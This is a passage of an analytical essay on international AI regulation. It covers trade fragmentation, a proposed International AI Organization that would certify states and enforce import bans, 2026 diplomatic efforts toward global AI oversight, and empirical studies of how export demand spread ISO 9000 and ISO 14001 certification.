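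CCIA asks governments to rely on international standards and to treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones. It also wants trade rules against the "unwarranted disclosure" of source code and algorithms. Such rules would protect its members' trade secrets, but they could make it harder for regulators to inspect models, depending on what counts as unwarranted. The US government has taken up the industry's complaints about European digital rules.

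The WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, worries more that trade requirements will divide markets than that they will protect home firms. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024) cites a comparison by Fritz and colleagues of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the United States. The governments had different priorities, and those that shared a priority often chose different requirements to achieve it. Even when they chose the same requirement, they worded it differently or applied it to different systems. The Secretariat calls much of this divergence unintended. It expects more divergence where rules concern dignity or fairness, because societies disagree about what these mean.

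There is less evidence on cost. The Secretariat reports that the chief executive of Canvass AI, a start-up that sells AI to industry, told a WTO workshop that divergent rules strained the company's resources and made it harder to enter new markets. It also cites an estimate that splitting the world into blocs with separate rules on data flows would cost more than 1% of real GDP. There is no equivalent estimate for AI safety rules.

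The Secretariat repeated its warning in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), which says that AI will bring widely shared growth only if governments prevent fragmented digital regulation, and calls for a trading system with the WTO "at its core". In September 2026 the WTO warned that trade in general could fragment, with the poorest countries hit hardest, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform* (2026). Stephenson and Li's World Economic Forum article, *How a new generation of trade barriers is reshaping global services* (2026), lists differences in AI regulation among the biggest new barriers to trade in services.

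The WTO exists to negotiate and oversee common trade rules, so it has an obvious interest in presenting differing rules as a problem. The Secretariat also states that its reports do not necessarily reflect the views of WTO members, who write the rules.

### How fragmentation could make AI less safe

The Secretariat lists mostly economic costs of fragmentation, such as lost trade and slower innovation. But duplicated rules could also reduce safety, even if each rule is sensible by itself.

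Few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. If the world had 60 of them and each test occupied ten for a month, they could carry out 72 tests a year. That would cover 72 models if one test per model were enough, but only 24 if three governments each insisted on their own, and the other 48 would go untested or have to wait. Repeat testing is sometimes useful, since a second team may find something the first one missed. That is most likely when the second team uses a different method, and much less likely when it repeats the same test to fill in another country's form.

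Information about failures can also end up in separate places. Suppose a medical AI system gives a dangerous dose once in each of three countries. Each regulator sees a single incident and may put it down to bad luck, whereas anyone with all three reports would suspect a fault in the system. This could happen even within the EU, because someone has to connect the incidents before regulators coordinate. Crum explains that national authorities supervise high-risk systems once they are on the market and coordinate only when a problem clearly crosses borders.

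Different rules also give developers a reason to release new models first where the rules are weakest. They can earn money there while they prepare for stricter markets, and the first users bear the risk of undiscovered faults. Regulators elsewhere might learn from what goes wrong if they hear about it. A later release would not protect the stricter markets from some dangers, because a person who uses a model to plan a cyberattack can target any country.

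All three concerns follow from plausible incentives, but the size of the effects is hard to estimate. They are strongest as arguments against differences in testing and reporting, many of which a government could remove while keeping its own view of which risks are acceptable.

### When different rules are useful

The case against fragmentation is weaker if nobody knows which rules work. If every country adopted the same bad rule, none could discover the mistake by seeing better results elsewhere. Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, develops this idea using "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes governments that face a common problem and share some broad goals but are very unsure how to reach them. No central authority sets the rules, so each government tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies what seems to work.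 Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ.

Crum thinks this describes AI better than the Brussels Effect does. Developers can easily adapt many applications to different countries, which leaves governments room to try different rules. The AI Act mostly sets out procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later. It also tries two methods at once, with national authorities mainly supervising high-risk applications and the Commission's AI Office supervising general-purpose models. Experience may show that controlling the models removes most of the danger from the applications, or that controlling the applications is more effective. Other governments could learn from the results without copying the whole Act.

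This is a good reply to anyone who treats every difference between national rules as a drawback, but it holds only if governments can compare their results. If one country counts only injuries as incidents, another includes near misses and a third keeps its reports secret, they will learn little from having different rules. The differences also have to be worth testing. Countries that require the same safety test but refuse one another's certificates will learn nothing about safety from the refusal.

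Governments must also be willing to copy better rules from abroad. A company that benefits from a national rule has good reason to defend it even after a foreign one has proved better, so protection can stop countries from learning from each other, which is the supposed benefit of having different rules. Crum is fairly optimistic about cooperation and cites a joint statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a sign of shared goals. China and all the EU member states supported the statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

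The reply fails most clearly when an experiment's harm spreads beyond the country that chose it, or when nobody can undo the harm. A country that tries weak rules for hiring software mostly puts its own job applicants at risk, and it can change the rules later. If it tries weak rules for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, it also puts people in countries with strict rules at risk.

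## The proposal to tie market access to certified AI oversight

Trade alone may do little to stop a country from tolerating badly tested models, because its developers will follow a stricter foreign rule only if they sell abroad and find it cheaper to make one version of a model than two. Some people therefore want governments to design trade rules under which a country loses access to foreign markets unless it supervises its own AI industry.

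*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by academics but with two contributors from Microsoft, proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would inspect and certify states rather than companies. Certified states would trade AI with one another and refuse AI from everyone else. The plan excludes systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, partly because arms control is slow and partly because private companies do most of the advanced work. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion by the US government.

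### From standards to import bans

The IAIO would start by agreeing minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set, under which every state would have to run a licensing system. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act's heaviest duties begin. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator what data, hardware and procedures it planned to use, and either it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The company would also need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Anyone running a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. These operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models and turn away unlicensed companies.

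Next, the IAIO would audit each state to check that it had passed the necessary laws and could reliably enforce them. This resembles the accreditation of auditors, except that the body being inspected is a government. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, though the state would still impose any penalties.

Certified states would then bar imports if AI from an uncertified state appeared anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer in certified country A makes a hospital scanner whose software contains a model that a company trained in uncertified country C. Certified country B would refuse the scanner even though A has good regulators. The manufacturer would have a reason to drop C's model, and C's developer would lose business in a country where it never sold anything directly.

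Certified states could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. Exporters of missile technology and of chemicals that can be used in weapons already coordinate this way. Under their "no undercut" policy, a buyer refused by one member can't simply go to another.

Finally, the IAIO could make these bans a condition of certification. A state with excellent AI regulators would then still fail certification if it kept importing uncertified AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, lists the import ban among the IAIO's standards and the export ban as a possible addition.

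### Why members would enforce the bans

States often fail to enforce international agreements because punishing a violator hurts the punisher too, while all the members share the benefit, so each would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues argue that their last condition reverses this problem, and an example with invented figures shows how.

Suppose a state earns $100 million a year from exports that contain AI, and its residents gain $40 million a year from AI imports. Running a regulator that the IAIO would accept costs $20 million. Both exports and imports are spread evenly over the world market, and all certified states enforce the ban. If the state stays out, it loses its exports to the certified bloc. If it joins, it pays for the regulator and gives up imports from outside the bloc. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars.

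| Share of world market already certified | Exports lost by staying out | Cost of the regulator | Import gains lost by joining | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 32 | −32 |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 8 | 52 |

If *s* is the certified share, the net gain from joining is 140*s* − 60, which becomes positive at about 43%. Joining becomes more attractive as the bloc grows, because there are more customers to lose by staying out and fewer suppliers to give up by joining. A ban on chip exports would increase the losses from staying out and lower the threshold.

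If certification did not depend on enforcing the ban, a member of the bloc at 60% could quietly let uncertified AI back in, regain $16 million of imports and keep its certificate. Every other member would face the same temptation, and if they all gave in, outsiders would have no reason to join. But if the member loses its certificate for dropping the ban, it gains $16 million and loses $60 million of exports. Closing its regulator as well would save another $20 million and still leave it worse off. Members who wanted to stop enforcing the ban would have to agree to change the standard, so the difficulty of collective action now favours enforcement.

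The same condition makes the bloc harder to start. At 20%, a state would break even by joining without the ban, because the regulator costs as much as the exports it saves. With the ban, the state would lose $32 million. The founders therefore have to care enough about safety to accept a loss, or include a few very large markets. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version needs more political will at the outset and could unravel if a key state left. In the example, if a market worth 25 points left a bloc at 60%, the bloc would fall to 35%, below the threshold, and every state with these figures would gain $11 million by leaving too.

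The certified bloc looks much like the standardization union in Gandal and Shy's model, whose members also bind each other to exclude outsiders. But an outsider can end its exclusion from the IAIO's bloc by regulating its developers, provided the certifiers judge it honestly.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues took the idea from three existing systems, in which an international body inspects states and leaves the punishment to others.

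The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can bar all of that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The FAA assesses the government's ability to supervise, so a careful airline can lose its American routes because its home regulator is weak. China accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, and the EU has a similar rule.

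In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits the states that have signed its conventions. If a state falls short, other countries can bar its ships from their ports or detain them there. Foreign ships that call at that state's ports may also face expensive inspections and delays at their next stop, which gives shipping companies a reason to avoid the non-compliant state's ports.

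The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its evaluators visit a country, check its laws and judge whether the authorities apply them. Countries with weak controls go on a public "grey" list or, in the worst cases, a "black" one. Of the three systems, this one relies most on private companies' caution, because foreign banks tend to examine payments from listed countries more closely or refuse them.

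### Do these systems change what states do?

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but these figures are weak evidence of how much certification contributed. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved enormously over those 75 years, and ICAO began its compulsory safety audits of states only in 1999. Trager and colleagues attribute much of the direct effect on safety to the wider network of national regulators, airlines and airports.

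The Kyrgyz Republic is a smaller but more informative case. After ICAO audited the country in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses abroad. The country resolved the safety concern. The threat of lost routes may have motivated the country, but its inspectors also needed training, which is why the IAIO plan includes help for states that want to comply.

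The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This large increase fits the idea that states respond to the lists, but the figure mostly reflects laws and rules on paper. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trends in money laundering are hard to measure and that scholars disagree about how effective the FATF has been.

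A government that fears the grey list has a strong incentive to pass the recommended laws but a weaker one to prosecute well-connected launderers. Passing the laws without enforcing them would be symbolic adoption by a state instead of a firm. The FATF tries to detect this by also rating countries on 11 outcomes, and the IAIO would need something similar. The lists may also delay an honest exporter's payments because of its government's failures. Poor countries may assign scarce officials to satisfying evaluators when they have more serious crimes to pursue.

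Some broader evidence favours the plan. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with trade and financial enforcement provisions were the most likely to succeed. But governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would explain only part of the treaties' success.

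### Tracing AI inside a product

Ports and airports can tell which country is responsible for a ship or airliner from its flag or registration. But a customs officer inspecting an imported scanner can't see which AI model its software contains, or which model helped an engineer design its casing. Read literally, the ban covers both uses of AI. Trager and colleagues even suggest an import standard under which all AI involved in developing a product must have been trained in a certified state. Since engineers now use AI for much of their ordinary work, that standard could raise doubts about whether most manufactured goods comply.

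The closest existing practice is chain-of-custody auditing, which timber companies use to show that wood came from a well-managed forest. Each company that handles the wood keeps records and sells only to other certified companies. This works for goods that look identical whatever their origin. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and detecting tampering, but they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

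Those techniques are most useful when everyone in the chain wants to prove where a file came from. A company that has saved money by using an uncertified model wants to hide that. It could download an open model and run it on its own machines, or use the model for design work and leave no trace of it in the product. The ban looks workable for models that companies sell openly as a service, for the chips that train them and perhaps for a short list of high-risk products. It looks much weaker for AI that a company used at an earlier stage and then removed. A narrower ban would put less pressure on uncertified states, but customs officers might be able to apply it.

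### States that can afford to stay outside

The aviation, shipping and banking systems put the most pressure on countries that need access to bigger markets. With advanced AI, the states whose developers matter most also have the biggest markets, so they can go longer without a certificate. A bloc without the United States would have particular trouble. If Europe joined one, for example, it would have to ban nearly every chatbot its residents use. In the terms of the invented example, the import gains lost by joining would be far more than $40 million.

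The threat to withhold chips also depends on which countries join. A few countries dominate the supply chain for specialised AI chips, and if they stayed outside, the bloc would have little to withhold.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, which made it easier to run the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Their interests diverge more on AI regulation. Trager and colleagues propose giving the leading AI states a reason to join and a share of control. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time, and the IAIO could do the same for AI. A few states could also start without the others and add members later. If the large powers can't agree within the UN, the IAIO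 could be an independent non-profit body like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names.

A small club would be quick to set up, and its members would trust one another with more information. But Trager and colleagues warn that other states might see its standards as less legitimate and comply with them less. As the example above shows, a club that starts well below the threshold also gives outsiders no commercial reason to join and may lose its own members before it grows.

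### Standards and the people who apply them

The IAIO cannot certify states until someone decides what good oversight is. Trager and colleagues make their proposal conditional on enough international agreement about minimum standards, and in 2023 they described testing models for dangerous abilities as an emerging field. They recommend settling the organisation's structure first, within six months of a global summit, and developing the standards separately. Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944, but engineers could already study how aircraft failed.

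Licensing partly avoids the problem, because the IAIO can check whether a state has a regulator that knows where the chips are and sees each large model before its release, even before there is an agreed test for whether a model is safe. The certificate would then be useful evidence that a state has a competent office reviewing its developers, but it would not show that their models are safe. The computing threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

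Certification also gives power to whoever grants it. A majority on the board could fail a rival country's regulators on a technicality and close dozens of markets to that country's companies at once. That would do far more damage than an awkward national rule. Inspectors could also pass on trade secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and that a state might use the IAIO to learn about the work in a competitor's laboratories.

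To reduce the first danger, the group would put AI experts, civil society groups and states with and without advanced AI industries on the board, and it wants safeguards against political use. To reduce the second, it would leave inspection of the most advanced companies to their own governments, which would act as a "firewall" between company secrets and the IAIO. But the United States would then have to believe Chinese regulators' accounts of Chinese laboratories, and vice versa. A suspicious state could run its own assessment, as US aviation officials do, but the group expects demands to inspect foreign companies to be controversial, and such demands might make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

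Whether trade law would allow the import bans at all is a separate question, though Trager and colleagues believe that it would.

### The 2026 campaign for an international body

Governments have come closer to agreeing on an international AI institution than on penalties for states that ignore it. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway led. Leaders or ministers from 20 states signed it, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Four days later the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language news report.

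The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first two functions overlap with the IAIO's, but convening states is much milder than exclusion from a market.

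The call includes no trade measures, such as an import ban or chip restrictions, and no certification of states. It also lacks the two largest AI powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that day that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He said the US would instead watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

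The Commission has kept up its support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. By late November, Uuk writes, the EU had renewed the effort through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had weakened Trump's opposition. Canada has proposed its own "technology stability" board, and on 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for a global safety board to be set up very soon, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

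The UN already has a scientific panel that assesses AI risks and a Global Dialogue, first held in Geneva in July 2026, in which states discuss AI rules (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres is urging members to set up a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the end of 2027.

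Some states and companies have made more specific promises. In November six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, backed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The UK and Norway agreed the same month to share methods of testing AI, but their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal rights or obligations.

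The UK will hold the next G20 presidency, and Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement there. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. For now, governments that attach conditions to trade in AI do so on their own authority, as the United States did with its export-control order of June 2026. The EU comes nearest to the IAIO's import rule, since its AI Act can keep a foreign system off the European market. But the Act's requirements apply to the system and its provider, so a developer from a country with no AI regulator can still sell in Europe if it meets them.

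## Did export demand spread ISO certification?

The number of ISO 9000 certificates grew from about 46,600 in September 1993 to about 272,000 at the end of 1998, according to Guler, Guillén and Macpherson's *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002). No treaty obliged anyone to adopt the standard, and no bloc of states banned goods from countries without it. The United Kingdom held 60% of the certificates in September 1993. British firms had a head start because ISO 9000 drew on a British standard for which about 6,000 certificates already existed in 1987. The reason Brazil, Israel and Thailand each had more than a thousand by 1998 is less obvious.

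The usual explanation for the spread of ISO certification is that large European firms certified early and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. Once some exporters in a country had certificates, other local firms followed, even if they sold nothing to Europe. This explanation rested mostly on anecdotes until Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, broke it into conditions that all had to hold and tested them on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with the explanation for part of the spread. Corbett concludes that a firm that exports goods to a country may also be importing that country's management practices.

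There is also direct evidence that buyers made such demands. Guler and colleagues cite a 1991 survey in which more than half of the large firms in five European countries required certified supplies. Quality Digest reported that Ford would require its manufacturing suppliers to certify at least one site to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001 and all their sites by July 2003. General Motors (GM) set a deadline of the end of 2002, and a spokesperson expected the requirement to affect at least 5,000 suppliers. GM preferred an outside audit but would accept a signed declaration from an executive, so some suppliers could comply without appearing in a count of certificates.

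Nine countries are too few to show how much of the worldwide spread came from export demand, so most researchers have compared certificate counts across many more countries.

### Measuring pressure from foreign buyers

Researchers know roughly how many certificates each country has and where its exports go, but not which customers demanded a certificate from which suppliers. So they assume that a market with many certified firms also contains many buyers who want certified suppliers.

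Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, calculate the export pressure on country *i* as

Pᵢ = Σⱼ Cⱼ × (Eᵢⱼ / Eᵢ)

where Cⱼ is the number of certificates in destination *j*, Eᵢⱼ is the value of *i*'s exports to *j*, and Eᵢ is the value of all *i*'s exports. The result is an average of the destinations' certificate counts, in which the destinations that buy the most count the most.

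Suppose there are only two destinations, market A with 10,000 certificates and market B with 500. The table shows the pressure on two invented exporters, X and Y, before and after their exports grow.

| Exporter | Exports to A | Exports to B | Export pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $8 billion | $2 billion | 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 8,100 |
| Y | $2 billion | $8 billion | 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 500 = 2,400 |
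| Y, after doubling its exports to both | $4 billion | $16 billion | 2,400 |
| X, after adding $10 billion of exports to B | $8 billion | $12 billion | 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 500 = 4,300 |

X and Y export the same amount at first, but X is under more than three times as much pressure. Doubling Y's exports doesn't change the pressure on Y, because the same fraction still goes to each market.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged ISO 14001 certification if a country's major export markets had adopted the standard. Because the effect depended on where a country exported, the finding doesn't show that more trade in general spreads standards. An exporter whose customers have never heard of ISO 14001 has little reason to pay for a certificate, however much it sells to them. If its rivals in that market charge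 less because they ignore pollution, more trade might even push it to do the same, as people who fear a race to the bottom expect.

Export volume may still have had some effect. After accounting for where exports went, Berliner and Prakash found that countries that exported more relative to GDP had more ISO 14001 certificates.

The export measure also has some odd properties. In the table's last row, customers in A buy as much from X as before and presumably ask for as many certificates, but the calculated pressure falls by almost half. The number of certificates in a market also depends partly on the size of the country. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice* (Neumayer and Perkins, 2004) reports that China had 57,783 ISO 9000 certificates in 2001 and Australia had 26,750. For the same trade share, the formula would therefore assign China more than twice as much pressure as Australia,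 although Australia had about 30 times as many certificates per head. Berliner and Prakash repeated their analysis with certificates relative to GDP, which corrects for much of the effect of country size, and their main result for exports held.

Guler and colleagues used a different formula for ISO 9000. They counted imports as well as exports and squared each partner's share of the total, assuming that a dominant partner has more than a proportional influence. If X and Y split their imports between A and B in the same way as their exports, X would score 6,420 and Y only 720. Squaring greatly reduces the score of a country with many partners. A country that traded equally with 100 others, each with 10,000 certificates, would score just 100. Guler and colleagues got similar results without squaring, so squaring probably matters little. Counting imports is a bigger problem for studying buyers'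 demands, because foreign suppliers can't usually make a country's firms certify.

### States, multinationals and trading partners

ISO 9000 could also have spread without demand from foreign customers. A government can ask its contractors for certificates, and a multinational can ask its subsidiaries and their local suppliers for them. Firms may also seek certification to copy foreign competitors.

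Guler and colleagues compared these carriers in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They measured the state's importance as a buyer by government consumption relative to GDP, and the presence of multinationals by the stock of foreign investment relative to GDP. They measured competition by how closely a country's mix of traded products resembled that of other countries with many certificates, whether or not those countries traded with each other. Their main model related changes in each country's certificates to changes in the four measures a year earlier. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a long engineering tradition.

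All four measures predicted more certificates. Taken at face value, a 10% rise in the trade measure went with about 7% more certificates, compared with about 4.5% for government consumption, 3.6% for foreign investment and 1.4% for competitors' certificates. These figures don't rank the four by importance. Government consumption seldom rises 10% relative to GDP quickly, but the trade measure could do so in a few months because certificates worldwide were growing by about 40% a year.

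The results for trading partners and multinationals are also more robust. When Guler and colleagues tried a simpler statistical method, the effects of the state and of competitors were no longer significant. They attributed this to the method, which is poorly suited to counts of certificates. But Neumayer and Perkins, who followed 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, also found no effect of general government involvement in the economy. They measured that involvement differently, using an index that includes state ownership of businesses, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

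Neumayer and Perkins found that exports to the EU and Japan had an effect on certification. They chose these markets because both had adopted ISO 9000 early. A country that exported an extra 10% of its GDP to them had about 13% more certificates per head, after controlling for its count the year before. The effect was somewhat larger among developing countries alone. However, the model left out exports to the rest of the world, so the results might look much the same if exporting to any market encouraged certification.

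Governments also encouraged certification. From 1989 the EU let manufacturers use ISO 9000 to help show that their products met European requirements, which gave European firms and their suppliers a strong reason to certify. A Thai firm that certified to please a German customer may therefore have been responding indirectly to European law, even though this looks like export demand in the data.

Exports alone also can't explain why adoption was so uneven. In 2001 Europe had 53% of the world's ISO 9000 certificates and the Far East 25%, while Africa and West Asia together had less than 4%. Bangladesh had 38 certificates. Neumayer and Perkins found more certificates where more people attended secondary school, manufacturing made up more of the economy, telephones were common and the regulatory burden on business was light. Schooling probably matters because ISO 9000 requires so much planning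 and record-keeping, and a supplier needs staff who can do that work even when a foreign customer asks for a certificate.

ISO 14001 shows that a standard can reach more countries while the gaps in adoption between them widen. In an earlier study, Potoski and Prakash measured this inequality by dividing the standard deviation of countries' certificate counts by the mean. The ratio rose from 2.57 in 1997 to 2.91 in 2000, and it also rose among the rich countries of the OECD.

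### When buyers distrust the exporter's government

Suppose a Swedish clothing company buys cloth from two dye works, one in Denmark and one in Nigeria. It can't see how either one disposes of its waste. It may assume that Danish inspectors would catch a serious polluter, but it has less faith in Nigerian inspectors. The Nigerian firm may be just as clean, but its country's reputation will count against it unless it can prove that it is. An ISO 14001 certificate is one way to do that, if the Swedish company knows the standard and trusts it.

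Berliner and Prakash tested this idea on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They used a World Bank index of how well each country controls corruption as a stand-in for how well it enforces environmental law, partly because corruption is easier for foreign customers to see than enforcement. As they expected, pressure from export markets increased certification where control of corruption was weak, and the effect faded as control improved.

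The finding that exports mattered "only" in poorly regulated countries is better read to mean that they mattered in most countries, with the best-governed as the exception. The export effect disappears at a score of about 1, roughly the level of Botswana, Slovenia and Uruguay in 2009, and most countries score lower than that. For foreign investment, which Berliner and Prakash measured in a similar way, the effect disappears at about zero, the level of Brazil, Ghana and Turkey.

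Corrupt countries had fewer certificates overall, which counts against the suspicion that certificates spread there because they were easy to buy. If cheap or crooked audits were the reason, certificates should have multiplied in all corrupt countries, not mainly in those that exported to markets where ISO 14001 was common.

The effect was modest. In a country with a corruption score of −1 (about the level of Azerbaijan, Nigeria or Paraguay) and otherwise average characteristics, moving from well below average export pressure to well above average, a change of two standard deviations, added 3.27 certificates. That is noticeable when half of the yearly country counts were 18 or lower, but it doesn't come close to explaining China's count, which passed 55,000 during the period. Export demand may do more to introduce a standard to a country than to make it common there.

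The finding held up in several checks, including one limited to developing countries and one using a different corruption index. Corruption may still be a proxy for something else that poorly governed countries share, such as a lack of local customers who care about certificates. Foreign demand would then be the only reason for firms there to certify, whatever foreigners thought of their inspectors. Berliner and Prakash controlled for income, which helps, but both explanations would lead us to expect similar results.

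### Imitation, promotion and worldwide growth

Trading partners are often neighbours, they may share a language, and their managers meet at the same conferences. A standard could spread through any of these ties, rather than through trade, and still appear to follow exports.

Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, used nine years of data from 56 countries to compare models in which certification spread through different kinds of ties between countries. In the models that best fit the data, ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while ISO 14001 spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries.

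This conflicts with the studies that trace the spread of ISO 14001 to exports. Berliner and Prakash, who studied more countries over a longer period, found that exports mattered and that a shared border or official language did not. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2011) found that trade ties mattered throughout 1996 to 2006 in its 139 countries, while neighbours mattered only after 2000. Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured culture, since two countries can be culturally similar without sharing a language. Trade, distance and culture also overlap so much that small changes in the sample or method could change which one appears to matter. The evidence that export demand spread the standard is therefore stronger for ISO 9000, where the studies agree, than for ISO 14001.

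Worldwide growth in certification is hard to separate from the influence of trading partners. If every country's count rises because the standard has become fashionable, each country's count rises along with its partners' counts, even if the partners have no influence on it. The main model used by Guler and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem. In that model, the passage of time alone accounted for growth of about 59% a year before they added the measures of trade and competition, and about 12% afterwards. They take the drop as a sign that certification grew through trade networks, but the trade measures may instead have captured some of the worldwide growth.

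A better safeguard is to allow for a different worldwide change in each year, as Neumayer and Perkins did, and as Berliner and Prakash did in one of their checks. The export results held in both studies, so a global fashion can't account for all of them. A change that affected only some trading partners could still make the results misleading. For example, if carmakers built and certified plants in several neighbouring countries at once, certificates would rise together in countries that also happened to trade with one another.

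Imitation of competitors seems to have become more important as ISO 14001 matured. Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared the years up to 2000 with those from 2001 to 2006 and found that the estimated effect of trading partners' certificates fell by more than 40%, while the effect of competitors' certificates rose by more than 60%. The second figure deserves some scepticism because they list no control for worldwide growth in their published model. Nearly every country's products overlap somewhat with every other country's, so the measure of competitors' certificates rises almost everywhere when the world total rises.

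Trading partners can influence certification without demanding it. An exporter may hear about ISO 9000 from a foreign customer and adopt it because it sounds useful. Guler and colleagues concede that their data can't separate pressure from persuasion or copying, and Neumayer and Perkins say much the same about theirs. Neumayer and Perkins still suspect that pressure was the main cause, because firms in many surveys gave market access and customers' requirements as their leading reasons for certifying.

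Government promotion is a more plausible explanation for early adoption than for later adoption. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that countries whose governments were more committed to environmental protection adopted ISO 14001 faster before 2001, but not afterwards. Countries that helped draft the standard had more certificates in both periods, perhaps because they shaped it to suit their own firms. There is no equivalent evidence for ISO 9000 because counts of certificates by country begin in 1993, six years after the standard was published. Government support may therefore matter more for a new standard than the main ISO 9000 studies suggest.

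Certification may also change where a country's exports go, because a certificate can help a firm win customers in markets that value it. *International Standards and International Trade*, a study of ISO 9000 and trade flows, cites evidence that standards and trade volumes affect each other. Researchers usually address this by comparing this year's certificates with last year's trade. This helps only a little, because trade patterns change slowly and firms may certify in expectation of new customers.

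Published research probably also exaggerates the effect. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, combined published estimates of whether exporting firms are more likely to certify and found substantial publication bias, meaning studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

Despite these doubts, it seems likely that foreign buyers helped spread ISO 9000. The survey of firms and the comparisons of countries both suggest this, and they have quite different weaknesses. It remains unclear how much of the spread buyers caused.

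### Would AI standards spread the same way?

Export demand helped spread ISO certification under fairly specific conditions. There were many suppliers, and customers couldn't easily judge how those suppliers worked. Customers also recognised the certificate, and large markets had adopted it before most exporters did. The AI industry meets some of these conditions, but frontier developers meet few.

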